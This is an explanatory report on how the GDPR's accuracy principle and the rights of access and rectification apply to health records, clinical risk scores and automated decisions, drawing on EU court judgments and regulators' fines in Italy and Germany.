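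| Use of the entry in 2026 | What the entry is taken to mean | Is that accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining why a doctor ordered a lung test in 2014 | He smoked in 2014 | Yes |
| Research on how many people smoked in 2014 | He smoked in 2014 | Yes |
| Estimating his lifetime exposure to tobacco | He smoked in 2014, for an unknown number of years | Yes, but incomplete |
| A risk score with the input "current smoker" | He smokes now | No |

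The entry never changed, but the software dropped its date and turned a statement about 2014 into one about today. Under the invented formula used earlier, that error is enough for the practice to offer him treatment. The ICO makes the same distinction with addresses. After someone moves from London to Manchester, a record that they live in London is inaccurate, although a record that they once lived there is still accurate.

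Replacing "smoker" with "non-smoker" would correct the risk score but remove the fact that the man used to smoke, which a doctor who later investigates a cough needs to know. It is better to keep the 2014 entry and add a new dated entry saying "stopped smoking in 2017". Until somebody asks him, the practice doesn't know whether he smokes, so the correct input to the formula is "unknown".

A practice can hold a wrong entry without breaking the rule. A practice that asked him every year and never got a reply has a much better defence than one that never asked, although their scores for him are equally wrong.

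### Proof, design and impact assessment

Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for following the principles and requires it to be able to prove it. A hospital that cannot show how it checks its data therefore has a legal problem even if nobody has found an error. In its *Decalogo per la realizzazione di servizi sanitari nazionali* (2023), ten points on AI in national health services, Italy's data protection authority (the Garante Privacy) expects controllers to weigh their choices in advance and give specific reasons for them.

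For a risk score, those choices include how old an entry may be, how the formula treats blanks, and who tests the code mapping. The evidence also has to be about accuracy. The original tests of the veterans' drug data, for example, would have shown only that the data were delivered.

Article 25 requires controllers to build the data protection principles into a system from the design stage. In the smoking example, the designers could make the software read the date along with the entry and prompt for a new answer once the old one passes a set age. That is more dependable than a policy that requires busy staff to check the date.

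Article 35 requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, particularly when it uses new technology. The Garante Privacy says a national AI system for health care clearly needs one, because it would systematically process sensitive data about vulnerable people on a large scale. It wants a single national assessment, since separate local ones could not show whether the safeguards work across the whole system. It lists loss of data quality as a risk when databases are not synchronized or updated, which is close to what happened with the veterans' drug data.

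The Garante expects controllers to keep revising the impact assessment. If the risk remains high despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority. The Garante also advises health services to prefer suppliers that assess the impact of their products before selling them, but the services must still do their own assessment.

### What regulators ask of AI

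The AEPD illustrates the principle with what it calls a true story. Relatives took an elderly woman to hospital in a critical condition. During a hurried check-in, a clerk asked whether she was dependent on them, and they said yes because she lived with them. The clerk's question was a euphemism for whether she was disabled, and she was not. A triage algorithm, which sorts patients by urgency and likely benefit, used the answer and assigned her to palliative care only. One of the relatives, a prominent scientist, realised what had gone wrong, but nobody at the hospital would listen. He used personal contacts to "hack" the algorithm and get her immediate surgery, and within a week she was back to normal life.

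The AEPD gives no name, date or hospital, so nobody can check the account. It also doesn't say whether a computer or a person following a fixed procedure applied the algorithm. The story isn't evidence of how often such errors happen, but it illustrates how an algorithm can work as designed and still produce a disastrous result because the person answering a question understood it differently from the people who wrote it.

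The AEPD concludes that designers should define the meaning and possible values of every input, and work out how much each one affects the result. The people who ask and answer the questions should have this information too. If the relatives had known that one "yes" could rule out surgery, they would probably have asked what "dependent" meant.

The hospital might have applied the same rule to a woman who really was disabled and denied her surgery on the basis of correct data. Whether a triage system may treat disability that way is a question of fairness and discrimination law.

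#### Inputs, intermediate data and outputs

The AEPD applies the accuracy principle to input data, output data and the intermediate data a system creates between the two. Intermediate data are easy to overlook because neither the patient nor the doctor normally sees them. The QRISK2 mapping errors arose at this stage, so checking only the patients' records would have missed them. The AEPD also notes that a less precise algorithm can work well enough if its designers included safeguards for when it goes wrong.

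The Italian paper focuses mainly on outdated copies of health data. A national AI system would use data that doctors collected for treatment, which staff may later change, correct or add to. For example, a hospital may withdraw a suspected diagnosis of heart failure after the national system has copied it. The Garante warns that the system's services become less effective and less correct if it keeps using the earlier version. It also lists inaccurate or outdated training data among the causes of wrong predictions. It presents these as risks and does not measure how often they lead to harm.

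In the paper's one concrete case of harm, a system in the United States that estimated health risks for more than 200 million people tended to give Black patients lower risk levels than equally ill white patients, so Black patients missed out on care. The cause was the system's use of average health care spending to estimate need. The spending figures may all have been correct, but they were a poor measure of how ill people were, and checking individual entries would not have revealed the problem. On a purpose-based reading of accuracy, one could call the figures inaccurate for estimating need, though most lawyers would probably treat the case as discrimination first.

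The EDPS connects the two meanings of accuracy when it discusses outputs. An organisation that doesn't test how often a model is right may end up using one that produces false personal data, and so risk breaching the legal principle. The EDPS recommends human review, tests on unusual cases, a way for users to report errors, and continuous monitoring of whether incoming data are complete and consistent. It also advises buyers to ask suppliers for the statistical properties of the training data, so that they can compare the people in those data with their own population. The guidance is for EU institutions, which follow a separate regulation with the same accuracy rule. It doesn't bind hospitals, but they could sensibly use it as a checklist.

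The newest European text on accuracy and AI only indirectly concerns hospitals. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a July 2026 draft that was open for comment until 30 October 2026, covers private companies that collect data from the internet to train models. The EDPB recommends that they use reliable sources, timestamp the data and validate them before training. According to a law firm's summary, Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*, the draft extends the accuracy duty to personal data that the trained model outputs. The draft does not apply to an organisation's own data, so it does not cover a hospital that trains a model on its patients' records.

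The planned joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act may be more relevant. The EDPB promised in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) to publish them in 2026.

### How much checking is reasonable?

If a hospital holds ten million entries and staff need one minute to check each, checking them all would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 100 people working full time for a year, and many entries would be out of date again by the end. No sensible reading of "every reasonable step" requires this, but a hospital can't use the size of the task as a reason to check nothing.

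The ICO says the effort put into checking data should match the data's importance. An employer hiring a driver has to see proof that the applicant is entitled to drive the vehicle, but need not check whether he worked as Father Christmas in a department store 20 years ago. If a decision may significantly affect someone, the organisation may need independent confirmation of the facts. Information from a reliable source usually needs no second check, unless a mistake could have serious consequences or common sense suggests an error. So a hospital can normally trust its laboratory's results, but it should check a record that gives a patient's age as minus four.

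Thomas Helbing adds that the law generally demands stricter checks when an organisation collects data than for data it already holds. Clinical AI mostly uses existing records, so this rule alone would mean lighter checks. But Helbing also calls for stricter checks on data that form the basis of a decision, and old entries become such data when a hospital connects them to a risk score. It therefore makes sense for the hospital to check the fields the score will use at that point, as if it were collecting them for the first time.

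Even then, the hospital or practice doesn't have to check every patient. In the invented heart-risk formula, a recorded smoker's entry affects whether treatment is offered only if the calculated risk is between 10% and about 18%. Suppose the practice has 1,000 recorded smokers, and 150 of them are in this range with entries more than a year old. Asking those 150 whether they still smoke, at five minutes each, takes twelve and a half hours. Patients whose smoking status is blank need a similar check if their calculated risk is between about 5% and 10%, because the formula treats a blank as "no".

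Selecting entries this way is much easier to defend than checking all of them or none, and the practice can document the selection for Article 5(2). It has to repeat the selection for each use, because an entry that makes no difference to a heart-risk score may determine whether a drug alert appears. The regulation sets no maximum error rate. A hospital with 2% of its smoking entries wrong could be complying if it checked the ones that mattered, while another with 1% wrong could be in breach if it ignored repeated warnings.

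### Accuracy and collecting less data

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. This can conflict with accuracy, because checking one fact often means collecting another. A hospital needs a date of birth or an identification number to tell apart two patients with the same name, and it needs to know its patients' ethnicity to find out whether a risk score works equally well for all ethnic groups.

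Biasin reports that the scholars Finck and Biega see "unacknowledged trade-offs" here and have called on lawyers and computer scientists to work out how to balance the principles. Regulators may also be giving accuracy less attention. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which reviews the regulator's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, has a section on data minimisation but none headed accuracy.

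Data minimisation also requires data to be adequate, which reduces the conflict. The ICO says a doctor's initial diagnosis should stay in the record even if later tests disprove it, because the record may otherwise be inadequate for those who treat the patient next. A hospital that deleted every old entry to hold less data could therefore breach the data minimisation principle.

According to one view that Biasin cites, data should also be no more accurate than their purpose requires. Biasin also cites the scholar Chen's warning that "over-accuracy" can lead to new forms of discrimination and leave people less room for manoeuvre. For example, a heart-risk formula that takes smoking as a yes-or-no input does not need the number of cigarettes per day or the date of every relapse.

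How a practice checks its data also matters. It could buy data on patients' shopping to keep its smoking records current, and might identify some smokers who say they have quit, but it would also learn a lot about patients that has nothing to do with their hearts. The ICO takes a similar view of companies that hold former customers' addresses for marketing. They need not use data-matching or tracing services to update the addresses, and could find it difficult to show that doing so was fair. Health data justify more effort than a mailing list, but the practice can simply ask the patient whether he smokes. This gives the practice the one fact it needs and lets him know that the practice is using it.

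## Can a patient have a wrong diagnosis or prescription corrected?

A patient in the EU can usually get a factual error, such as a wrong date of birth, corrected. A disputed diagnosis normally stays in the record, with at most a note beside it. The law on predictions such as risk scores is unsettled, but patients can demand correction of the facts used to make them.

An entry on a medication list is false if nobody prescribed the drug, but if a doctor prescribed the wrong drug, the entry is a true record of a mistake. In that case, the practice should stop the drug and record when it did so, but keep the entry.

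### From access to correction

Most patients have to see the record before they can dispute it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to a copy. In *FT v DW* (2023), a German patient who suspected that his dentist had made mistakes asked for his records, and the dentist wanted him to pay for the copy, as German law provided. The CJEU held that the first copy is free and that he did not have to give a data protection reason, even if he meant to use the copy against the dentist. He could also demand complete documents if he needed them to check that the data were accurate and complete. The judges warned that a summary by the dentist might leave out relevant data or reproduce them incorrectly. A summary by a language model presumably carries the same risk.

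Article 15 also entitles patients to ask who has received their data and, if the data came from someone else, what the controller knows about the source. The source matters because a GP practice may have copied a wrong diagnosis from a hospital letter. The patient then needs to ask the hospital to correct it too, or the hospital's next letter may reintroduce the error.

Article 16 requires the controller to correct inaccurate data "without undue delay". Patients can also have incomplete data filled in, for example by adding a supplementary statement. The controller usually has a month to reply and must give reasons if it refuses. The patient should say which entry is wrong and why, and enclose any evidence, because the controller may ask for it under the *Deldits* judgment.

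Under Article 18, a patient who disputes an entry can have its use restricted while the controller checks it. The controller may keep storing the entry but may otherwise use it only with the patient's consent, for legal claims, to protect another person's rights, or for important public interests. It must tell the patient before lifting the restriction.

Restricting the use of disputed data can be dangerous in medicine. If a man disputes his recorded penicillin allergy and the practice takes the entry out of use, its software will stop warning doctors about penicillin. The exceptions to restriction don't cover his own safety, so the practice should ask him to agree to keep the warning on until a specialist has tested him. Restricting a disputed smoking entry is less of a problem, because a risk score can treat his smoking status as unknown for a few weeks.

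Once the controller has corrected the entry, Article 19 requires it to tell every recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The controller must also tell the patient who the recipients are if the patient asks.

### Why the original entry stays

In *Can I Use the GDPR to have my medical records amended*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission compares a diagnosis to a snapshot of what a doctor thought at one moment with the information then available. If another doctor later reaches a different conclusion, it is still true that the first doctor made the original diagnosis. Like the ICO, the Commission wants the record to preserve the reasons for past treatment.

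Providers are also legally required to keep records, in Germany normally for ten years after treatment ends. Patients can ask for erasure under Article 17, but the right has exceptions for legal obligations, public health and legal claims. The Data Protection Commission expects these exceptions to cover medical records more often than not. The German dental case suggests another reason to keep the original. If dentists could overwrite their notes, a patient who suspected a mistake might lose the evidence needed to prove it.

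Staff should mark the wrong entry as wrong in a form that software can read, add the correct one, and record who made the change and when. A later reader can then see what the doctors believed during treatment and what they know now.

The snapshot argument is convincing for a dated consultation note but weaker for the problem list, which doctors and software treat as the patient's current conditions. An old diagnosis there can mislead them in the same way as the 2014 smoking entry.

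### The *Nowak* judgment

The leading judgment on whether people can correct someone else's assessment of them concerns an accountancy exam. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an open-book exam for the fourth time in autumn 2009. After challenging the result without success, he asked the accountants' institute in May 2010 for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but not his exam script, which it did not regard as personal data. The Irish Data Protection Commissioner agreed and declined to investigate his complaint. Three Irish courts ruled against him before the Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether an exam script is personal data.

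The CJEU ruled for Nowak in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), holding that personal data include opinions and assessments if their content, purpose or effect links them to a person. Nowak's exam answers met that test. So did the examiner's comments, even though they were also information about the examiner. The rights of access and rectification therefore applied to both the answers and the comments.

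However, Nowak could not use rectification to improve his answers. The CJEU judged accuracy by the purpose of the data, which was to show what he knew at the time of the exam. Wrong answers show that, so they are not inaccurate data. The court said the data would be inaccurate if, for example, the institute mixed up two candidates' scripts, part of a script went missing, or the comments did not correctly record the examiner's evaluation. It decided the case under the 1995 directive, but the GDPR keeps the link between accuracy and purpose.

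All three examples have counterparts in health records. A laboratory may file a result under another patient with the same name, a hospital letter may be missing its second page, or a doctor's "possible angina" may be recorded as "angina". The judgment does not settle the harder case, in which the record correctly states the doctor's opinion but that opinion was wrong.

### Can an opinion be inaccurate?

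Lawyers disagree about that case, and both sides rely on *Nowak*. Häuselmann and Custers (2024) describe the narrower view in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* before rejecting it. Wachter and Mittelstadt read the CJEU's judgments as excluding software inferences, opinions and assessments from rectification. Besides the exam answers, they can point to a 2014 judgment that an applicant could not use this right to change the legal analysis in an immigration file. Advocate General Pikamäe, who advises the CJEU, took a related position on credit scores. He wrote that people can correct inaccurate data used for the scoring, which seems to exclude the score itself.

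The advice of Ireland's Data Protection Commission comes close to the narrower view in practice. The Commission says providers are unlikely to revise a past diagnosis, and that it will never decide whether a diagnosis was correct, because it lacks the authority and expertise. It suggests a supplementary statement, which might note the patient's disagreement or point to a more recent diagnosis.

Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, argue that the accuracy principle already applies to opinions and that it should. In the IAPP's *Why the accuracy principle should apply to opinions*, they summarise the opposing view that only facts can be accurate or inaccurate, and that an opinion is by definition unproven.

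Häuselmann and Custers also favour the broader view. They read the limits in *Nowak* as specific to exams, which would be pointless if candidates could correct their answers afterwards. They accept that rectification cannot force anyone to change a value judgment, but argue that if the right covers a person's assessment of somebody, it must also cover a machine's. The EU authorities' guidelines on profiling likewise apply rectification to both the input and the output.

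The broader reading fits the judgment better, because the CJEU expressly applied rectification to the examiner's comments. Patients also have a stronger argument than exam candidates, because an exam script only has to show what the candidate knew on the day, whereas doctors also use a diagnosis to choose future treatment. A wrong diagnosis is unsuitable for that purpose even if the record reports it faithfully. However, no CJEU judgment has applied this reasoning to a diagnosis, and Biasin expects that patients' rights over medical opinions may differ between EU countries.

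#### The problem of proof

Even if the law covers opinions, the patient has to show that the entry is wrong. Häuselmann and Custers conclude from European and national judgments that people must supply objectively verifiable evidence for the version they want. This is easy for a date of birth but often impossible for an inference. Nobody can check a prediction about next year until then, if at all. Other inferences concern things only the patient can know. If software infers from a patient's voice that she is anxious, her word that she was calm may be the best evidence available, but it is not objectively verifiable. Many people also never learn that an inference about them exists.

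Matsumi and Solove argue that a prediction nobody can verify is not inaccurate, and that it should be judged by whether it is fair and avoids unwarranted harm. Häuselmann and Custers reply that accuracy in data protection law depends on the data's purpose, not only on whether the data is true. The problem, in their view, is that the law does not say how accurate such predictions must be.

Ausloos, Veale and Mahieu propose storing both versions when a person and a controller disagree, and requiring the controller to consider both. Häuselmann and Custers object that nobody knows what a controller must do with a supplementary statement. They would instead shift the burden of proof to the controller, which would have to change a contested inference or stop using it unless it could show that its own interests prevail. But a hospital could probably win such a dispute by showing that it needs a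 readmission score, without showing that the score was right.

### Three entries

The practical difference between the two views depends on the entry.

| Entry | If only facts can be inaccurate | If opinions and inferences can be too | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong blood group | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Correction after a new test |
| Disputed psychiatric diagnosis | Accurate as a record of the doctor's view | Possibly inaccurate, but hard to prove | Supplementary statement or newer diagnosis beside the old one |
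| 30% risk of readmission | Only the inputs are open to correction | Score possibly inaccurate, but hard to prove | Corrected inputs and a new calculation |

A laboratory can settle a dispute about a patient's blood group by testing a new sample. If the old result was wrong, the hospital should mark it as wrong but keep it, because staff may have relied on it. The hospital also needs to find out whether the first sample came from another patient, whose record may then be wrong too.

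Suppose one psychiatrist diagnosed a woman with bipolar disorder in 2016 and another concluded in 2024 that she did not have it. The second opinion is evidence against the first, but it is still an opinion, and a data protection regulator cannot decide which psychiatrist is right. She can ask the hospital to add the newer opinion and a statement that she disputes the older one. Her case for correction is much stronger if the first psychiatrist wrote "query bipolar disorder" and a coder left out the doubt, because the code then misstates what the psychiatrist thought. It is also stronger if the diagnosis relied on an event from another patient's notes. She can have that error corrected and ask the psychiatrist to reconsider the diagnosis.

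A predicted 30% risk of readmission is not wrong merely because the patient stays out of hospital, but the hospital can check whether it used the right data and whether the software calculated correctly. If the record counts three emergency admissions last year and the patient had only one, he can have the number corrected and ask for a new score. Arguing that the formula works badly for people like him would be much harder, because he would need the results of many other patients, which he has no right to see.

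### Checking the data behind a score

To correct an input, a patient has to know which inputs the software used. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with this problem in a case about credit. A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, the agency gave her a score that suggested very good credit. It said only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency supplied nothing more, so she went back to court to enforce the ruling.

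There, a court-appointed expert said she needed the mathematical formula, her own data and the value the agency had assigned to each factor. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The CJEU instead held that she had a right to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

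This kind of explanation would suit health scores well. Under the invented heart-risk formula, a practice could tell the former smoker that his risk is 10.9% because his record lists him as a current smoker, and that it would otherwise be 5.7%. He would notice the error at once. The formula alone would help him little unless he understood log-odds.

The right to this explanation covers only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a doctor weighs a risk score alongside other information, the patient probably cannot rely on that right. However, the CJEU noted that the right to check the input data comes from the general right of access, which has no such limit. The woman could also use the right of access to obtain the profile that the agency had actually produced for the phone company. Patients can therefore ask for both a score and the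 personal data behind it even when a doctor made the final decision.

The judgment also makes it harder for companies to withhold information by claiming trade secrets. A company that makes this claim must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases.

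### Where a correction stops

Suppose the former smoker's record has the right smoking entry but a false diabetes code. The practice agrees that the code is false, marks it as an error and removes it from his list of current conditions. His own doctor now sees the right information, but the false code may already be in other records.

The hospital has a copy from an old referral, and the eye-screening service may have another. The practice must notify both under Article 19 if it knows they received the code. Someone at the hospital still has to read the notice, find the patient and correct the code in its database. If the hospital has sent the diagnosis to a third organisation, the practice may not know about that copy. The patient can ask each organisation for its recipients and trace the copies himself, but few patients are likely to do so.

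Stored scores do not update automatically either. If the practice saved a heart risk of 11.9% while the false code was active, that number stays in the record until someone runs the formula again. Rerunning it gives 5.7%, and the doctor can then reconsider any treatment based on the old score. The practice should keep the old number with its date, but no program should use it as the current score.

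Machine-written summaries are harder to correct because they are prose. A sentence such as "he has diabetes and high blood pressure" usually has no link to the code it came from, so removing the code does not mark the sentence as wrong. The practice can generate a new summary, but the old one may be in a signed letter that other doctors have received. If a language model later reads that letter, it can reintroduce the wrong diagnosis.

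A patient's correction rarely reaches the models trained on his record. The developer would have to correct the data and retrain the model, which is expensive and would have hardly any visible effect, because one false code among hundreds of thousands of records barely changes a model's weights. If nobody can extract information about the patient from the model, it is also doubtful that the model contains any personal data of his to rectify. He gains far more if the model receives correct data about him the next time it calculates his score. Developers can still use the corrected record when they next train the model.

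Data travel between systems automatically, but corrections often depend on a person who reads a message and acts on it. A correction therefore probably fails most often when it has to reach another organisation or change a saved score or summary. For example, the faulty drug records of US veterans remained in the central database after Oracle had repaired the software.

### How requests fare in practice

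There is little evidence on how often patients who ask for a correction get one. The Data Protection Commission says it frequently receives complaints about refused requests to alter or erase medical records, but gives no number. A count of complaints would not give a success rate anyway, because patients who get their correction have no reason to complain. It would also miss patients who never ask, and in the Swedish survey of mental health patients, about four in ten of those who found an error or omission did nothing about it.

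Inferences are difficult to obtain. Häuselmann and Custers cite research showing that organisations often treat them as trade secrets and withhold them even from people who use their right of access. That research predates the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, which may make access easier.

Going to court is slow. More than seven years passed between Nowak's request and the CJEU's judgment. The Austrian woman won her ruling in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it in 2025. These were test cases on open questions, so an ordinary dispute should take less time. But a patient whose next prescription depends on the entry cannot wait a year. For most people, a doctor willing to look at the evidence will be more useful than the right to sue.

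### Online requests from 2029

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which creates the European Health Data Space, should make errors easier to find and report. In many places, patients who ask for their records still get paper or scanned documents. The regulation requires each country to offer a free online service where patients can see the main parts of their record as soon as staff have registered the data. Countries may delay access for a limited time, for example so that a doctor can explain a serious diagnosis in person.

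Patients will be able to request a correction through the same service. Where appropriate, the controller must check the request with a health professional. Patients may also add their own information, which the record must show as theirs, but they cannot change professionals' entries. A man who stopped smoking in 2017 could add this without waiting for an appointment. A risk score might not use his entry, however, because the European Union does not give patients' entries the same clinical or legal value as those of professionals.

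Two further rules could help a correction reach other organisations. Patients will be able to see who used the new access service for professionals to open their data, what they opened and when, for at least three years after each access. This gives patients a partial list of people who may have relied on a wrong entry. Records must also show who made or updated each entry and when.

Patients can also restrict professionals' access to parts of their record, such as a diagnosis they dispute. Professionals will not see that anything is missing, although they may get access in an emergency to protect the patient's vital interests. Restricting access hides an entry without correcting it, and can leave a doctor with a less complete record.

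The regulation as a whole applies from 26 March 2027, but these rights start later, depending on the type of data:

| Type of data | Rights apply from |
|---|---|
| Patient summaries, electronic prescriptions and records of dispensed medicines | 26 March 2029 |
| Scans, test results and discharge reports | 26 March 2031 |

A patient will therefore be able to dispute a wrong prescription through the new service two years earlier than a wrong laboratory result. Until then, the GDPR's existing rights apply to both. The legal test for a correction will not change, because the online request still relies on Article 16 of the GDPR. A patient who disputes a psychiatric diagnosis will be able to request a correction more easily, but will face the same argument about whether an opinion can be inaccurate.

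## Who answers for a decision made on wrong data?

Under the GDPR, the hospital or practice that uses the data normally answers first, because it is the controller. The clinician, the software supplier and whoever sent the faulty data may also have to answer, mostly under other rules, and one party's fault rarely excuses the others. But few known fines in health care have been imposed for inaccurate data, and a patient who wants compensation has to prove that the error caused harm.

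### Dividing responsibility

A controller can't pass its duty to the body that chose its software. Garante Privacy's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026) describes an Italian health authority where a nurse had opened patients' files for personal reasons. The region funded the records system centrally, so the authority had little say in how it worked. The regulator cited a March 2025 ruling by Italy's Court of Cassation that a health authority must use all its powers as controller to protect its data, and that regional rules do not excuse it from doing so. The dispute was about access, but the same reasoning would apply to a faulty code mapping in a system that a region supplied.

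A software supplier or other contractor is usually a processor, a body that handles data on the controller's behalf. The processor and the controller can both be at fault for the same error. In a case from Garante Privacy's *Relazione annuale 2022* (2023), a university hospital sent out pathology reports for a cancer prevention institute, and a man received the report of a patient with a similar surname. The regulator penalised the hospital for sending it and the institute for not supervising the hospital.

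The sender of faulty data is responsible for its own records, and the recipient is responsible for what it does with the copy. An employed doctor is not normally a data controller. Doctors are liable mainly under national rules on medical negligence, where the test is broadly whether a reasonably careful colleague would have noticed the error. A GP who runs a practice can be liable both as a controller and as a doctor. In 2025 the Italian regulator fined one such GP personally for recording consultations without properly informing patients.

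Suppose a man gets no preventive treatment because his heart risk appears too low. Who answers depends on the cause.

| Why the risk appeared too low | Who is likely to answer | On what ground |
|---|---|---|
| The practice never updated his smoking entry | The practice | It took no reasonable steps to keep the entry current |
| A hospital letter left out his diabetes | The hospital, and the practice if it had reason to doubt the letter | Each is the controller of its own record |
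| The software's code mapping dropped his diabetes | The supplier, and possibly the practice | Defective software; the practice's duty to check what it uses |
| The score was right, but the doctor misread it | The doctor or the doctor's employer | Medical negligence |

The practice's defence is strongest in the third case, because few practices could find a fault in a mapping table. Even then, it can't rely on the supplier's word alone. *Sanità, ecco il decalogo del Garante privacy sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale*, from the Italian family doctors' federation (FIMMG), reports that the Italian regulator expects controllers to use reliable AI systems and check regularly that they work.

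### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU had to decide whom this rule binds when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it.

A woman in Germany failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

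The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not do so because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

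Article 22 prohibits such decisions, even if nobody objects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. For health data, these exceptions apply only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and the controller must protect the person's rights.

The judgment also requires a national law that permits automated decisions under Article 22 to make controllers correct inaccuracies and minimise the risk of error. People must at least be able to give their view, challenge the decision and get a human to intervene.

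The case concerned credit, but the reasoning would also apply to some health scores. Suppose a regional agency calculates each patient's risk from surgery, and hospitals turn away almost everyone above a certain score. The agency would be making the decision, even though the hospitals refuse the patients. A patient with a false diagnosis in the data could demand an explanation from the agency, which knows how it calculated the score. An invitation to a routine check-up probably doesn't affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

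If one hospital both calculates and uses the score, it can explain both steps, so the gap that worried the judges does not arise. The harder question is then whether the hospital's doctor or its software makes the decision.

### Whether a clinician's sign-off is enough

Article 22 of the GDPR still covers a score that a person merely signs off on. In *The future regulation of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare services*, Meszaros, Minari and Huys (2022) contrast software that decides by itself whether a COVID-19 patient can leave hospital with software that only supports the doctors who decide. The second kind falls outside Article 22 only if human involvement is meaningful, which means that the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and does not just approve it routinely. Meszaros and colleagues note that how much oversight a medical professional must exercise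 is still debated.

The SCHUFA judgment suggests checking how often people depart from the score. If software marks 200 referrals as low priority and a nurse approves them all in an hour, each gets 18 seconds, and the hospital would struggle to show that the nurse decided anything. But frequent agreement doesn't prove that the review was a formality, because the scores may have been good. Better evidence of a real review would be that the nurse had time to read the referral letters, looked at facts the software didn't have, and could change the priority without asking anyone.

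In 2019 Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, held that an algorithm must not be the only basis for a decision. The Garante Privacy, the country's data protection authority, applies this principle to AI that processes health data.

Human review can satisfy Article 22 without catching the wrong data. A doctor who carefully reviews a score using the same faulty record sees the same false diagnosis, much as the nurse practitioner in the US prednisone case worked from a list that omitted the prescription. Human review therefore affects which rules apply to the decision, but it doesn't remove the hospital's duty to keep the data accurate or make the doctor solely responsible for an error the hospital should have prevented.

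### Five fines

Of the five fines often cited in discussions of health data and automated systems, only one is known to be based on accuracy, and only in part.

#### An invitation to a dead woman

A mother in Italy complained that the local health authority in Rieti had invited her daughter, who had died in 1995, to cervical cancer screening. Sanità Digitale's *Il Garante della privacy sanziona la Regione Lazio*, which reproduces the regulator's statement, explains that local health authorities generate these invitations from a platform run by the Lazio Region. The platform still listed the daughter as an ordinary patient.

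In September 2022 the regulator, the Garante Privacy, fined the region €100,000. The letter had come from Rieti, but the region was the controller of the data on the platform. According to the regulator, the region breached the accuracy principle because it had no suitable technical or organisational measures to keep that data up to date.

The share of the €100,000 fine that was for inaccuracy cannot be determined, because the *Lazio Region* entry in the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, lists breaches of the rules on lawfulness, transparency and health data as well as accuracy. The region had not correctly worked out which body was responsible for what, so it gave more than five million people faulty information about the use of their data. An earlier fine also counted against it.

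The case also depended on an Italian rule that extends data protection to dead people, whom the GDPR does not cover. In a country without such a rule, the regulator might have had no power to act on the same letter.

#### A patient mix-up in Germany

The Rhineland-Palatinate DPA's *Fine against hospital due to data protection deficits in patient management* (2019) announced a €105,000 fine in December 2019 against a hospital that had mixed up patients at admission and issued an incorrect invoice. The investigation found structural weaknesses in how the hospital managed patients and their data. The regulator did not name the hospital, but its redacted fine notice to the university hospital in Mainz, LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Bußgeldbescheid* (2019), gives the same total and almost certainly concerns the same case.

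The notice divides the total into fines of €65,000, €10,000 and €30,000. The regulator found that the first two breaches were due to negligence, but that the hospital had knowingly accepted the risk of the third. The hospital replied that there had been only one breach, which was slight, brief and without noticeable consequences.

The published copy blacks out the facts and the articles that the hospital breached, but the maximum penalties indicate which kinds of duty were involved. The €10,000 fine falls under the lower maximum, which covers security and other organisational duties. The other two fines, totalling €95,000, fall under the higher maximum, which covers patients' rights and the basic principles, including accuracy. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Hospital* entry lists only Article 32, on security, which cannot explain these two fines. Accuracy may have been one of the grounds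 for them, but so may lawfulness, confidentiality or a patient's right of access.

#### Risk profiles in north-eastern Italy

In December 2022 Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante Privacy, fined three health authorities in Friuli Venezia Giulia €55,000 each. They had used algorithms to classify patients by their risk of complications from COVID-19, so that doctors could choose suitable tests and treatment promptly. The regulator found that the authorities had no legal basis for this, had not informed patients and had not carried out an impact assessment. It ordered them to delete the resulting data.

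The region had asked for the profiles and specified how to make them, but the regulator held that each authority still had to check whether the request was lawful. It had taken the same view in February 2022 in the case of seven regions and one autonomous province that had processed their residents' health data at the Ministry of Health's request. The eight received only reprimands, partly because the data did not directly identify anyone and the ministry received only aggregated results.

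The authorities argued that predicting illness was part of ordinary health care, according to the lawyer Van Quathem. The regulator disagreed and required patients' specific consent. Its 2025 report calls instead for a law that explicitly sets the purposes and safeguards of such profiling. Van Quathem warned that the regulator's strict reading could affect many kinds of health technology if other EU regulators adopted it.

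None of these fines was based on whether the risk profiles were correct, so an authority with perfect data would have broken the same rules.

### Why accuracy is so rarely the ground

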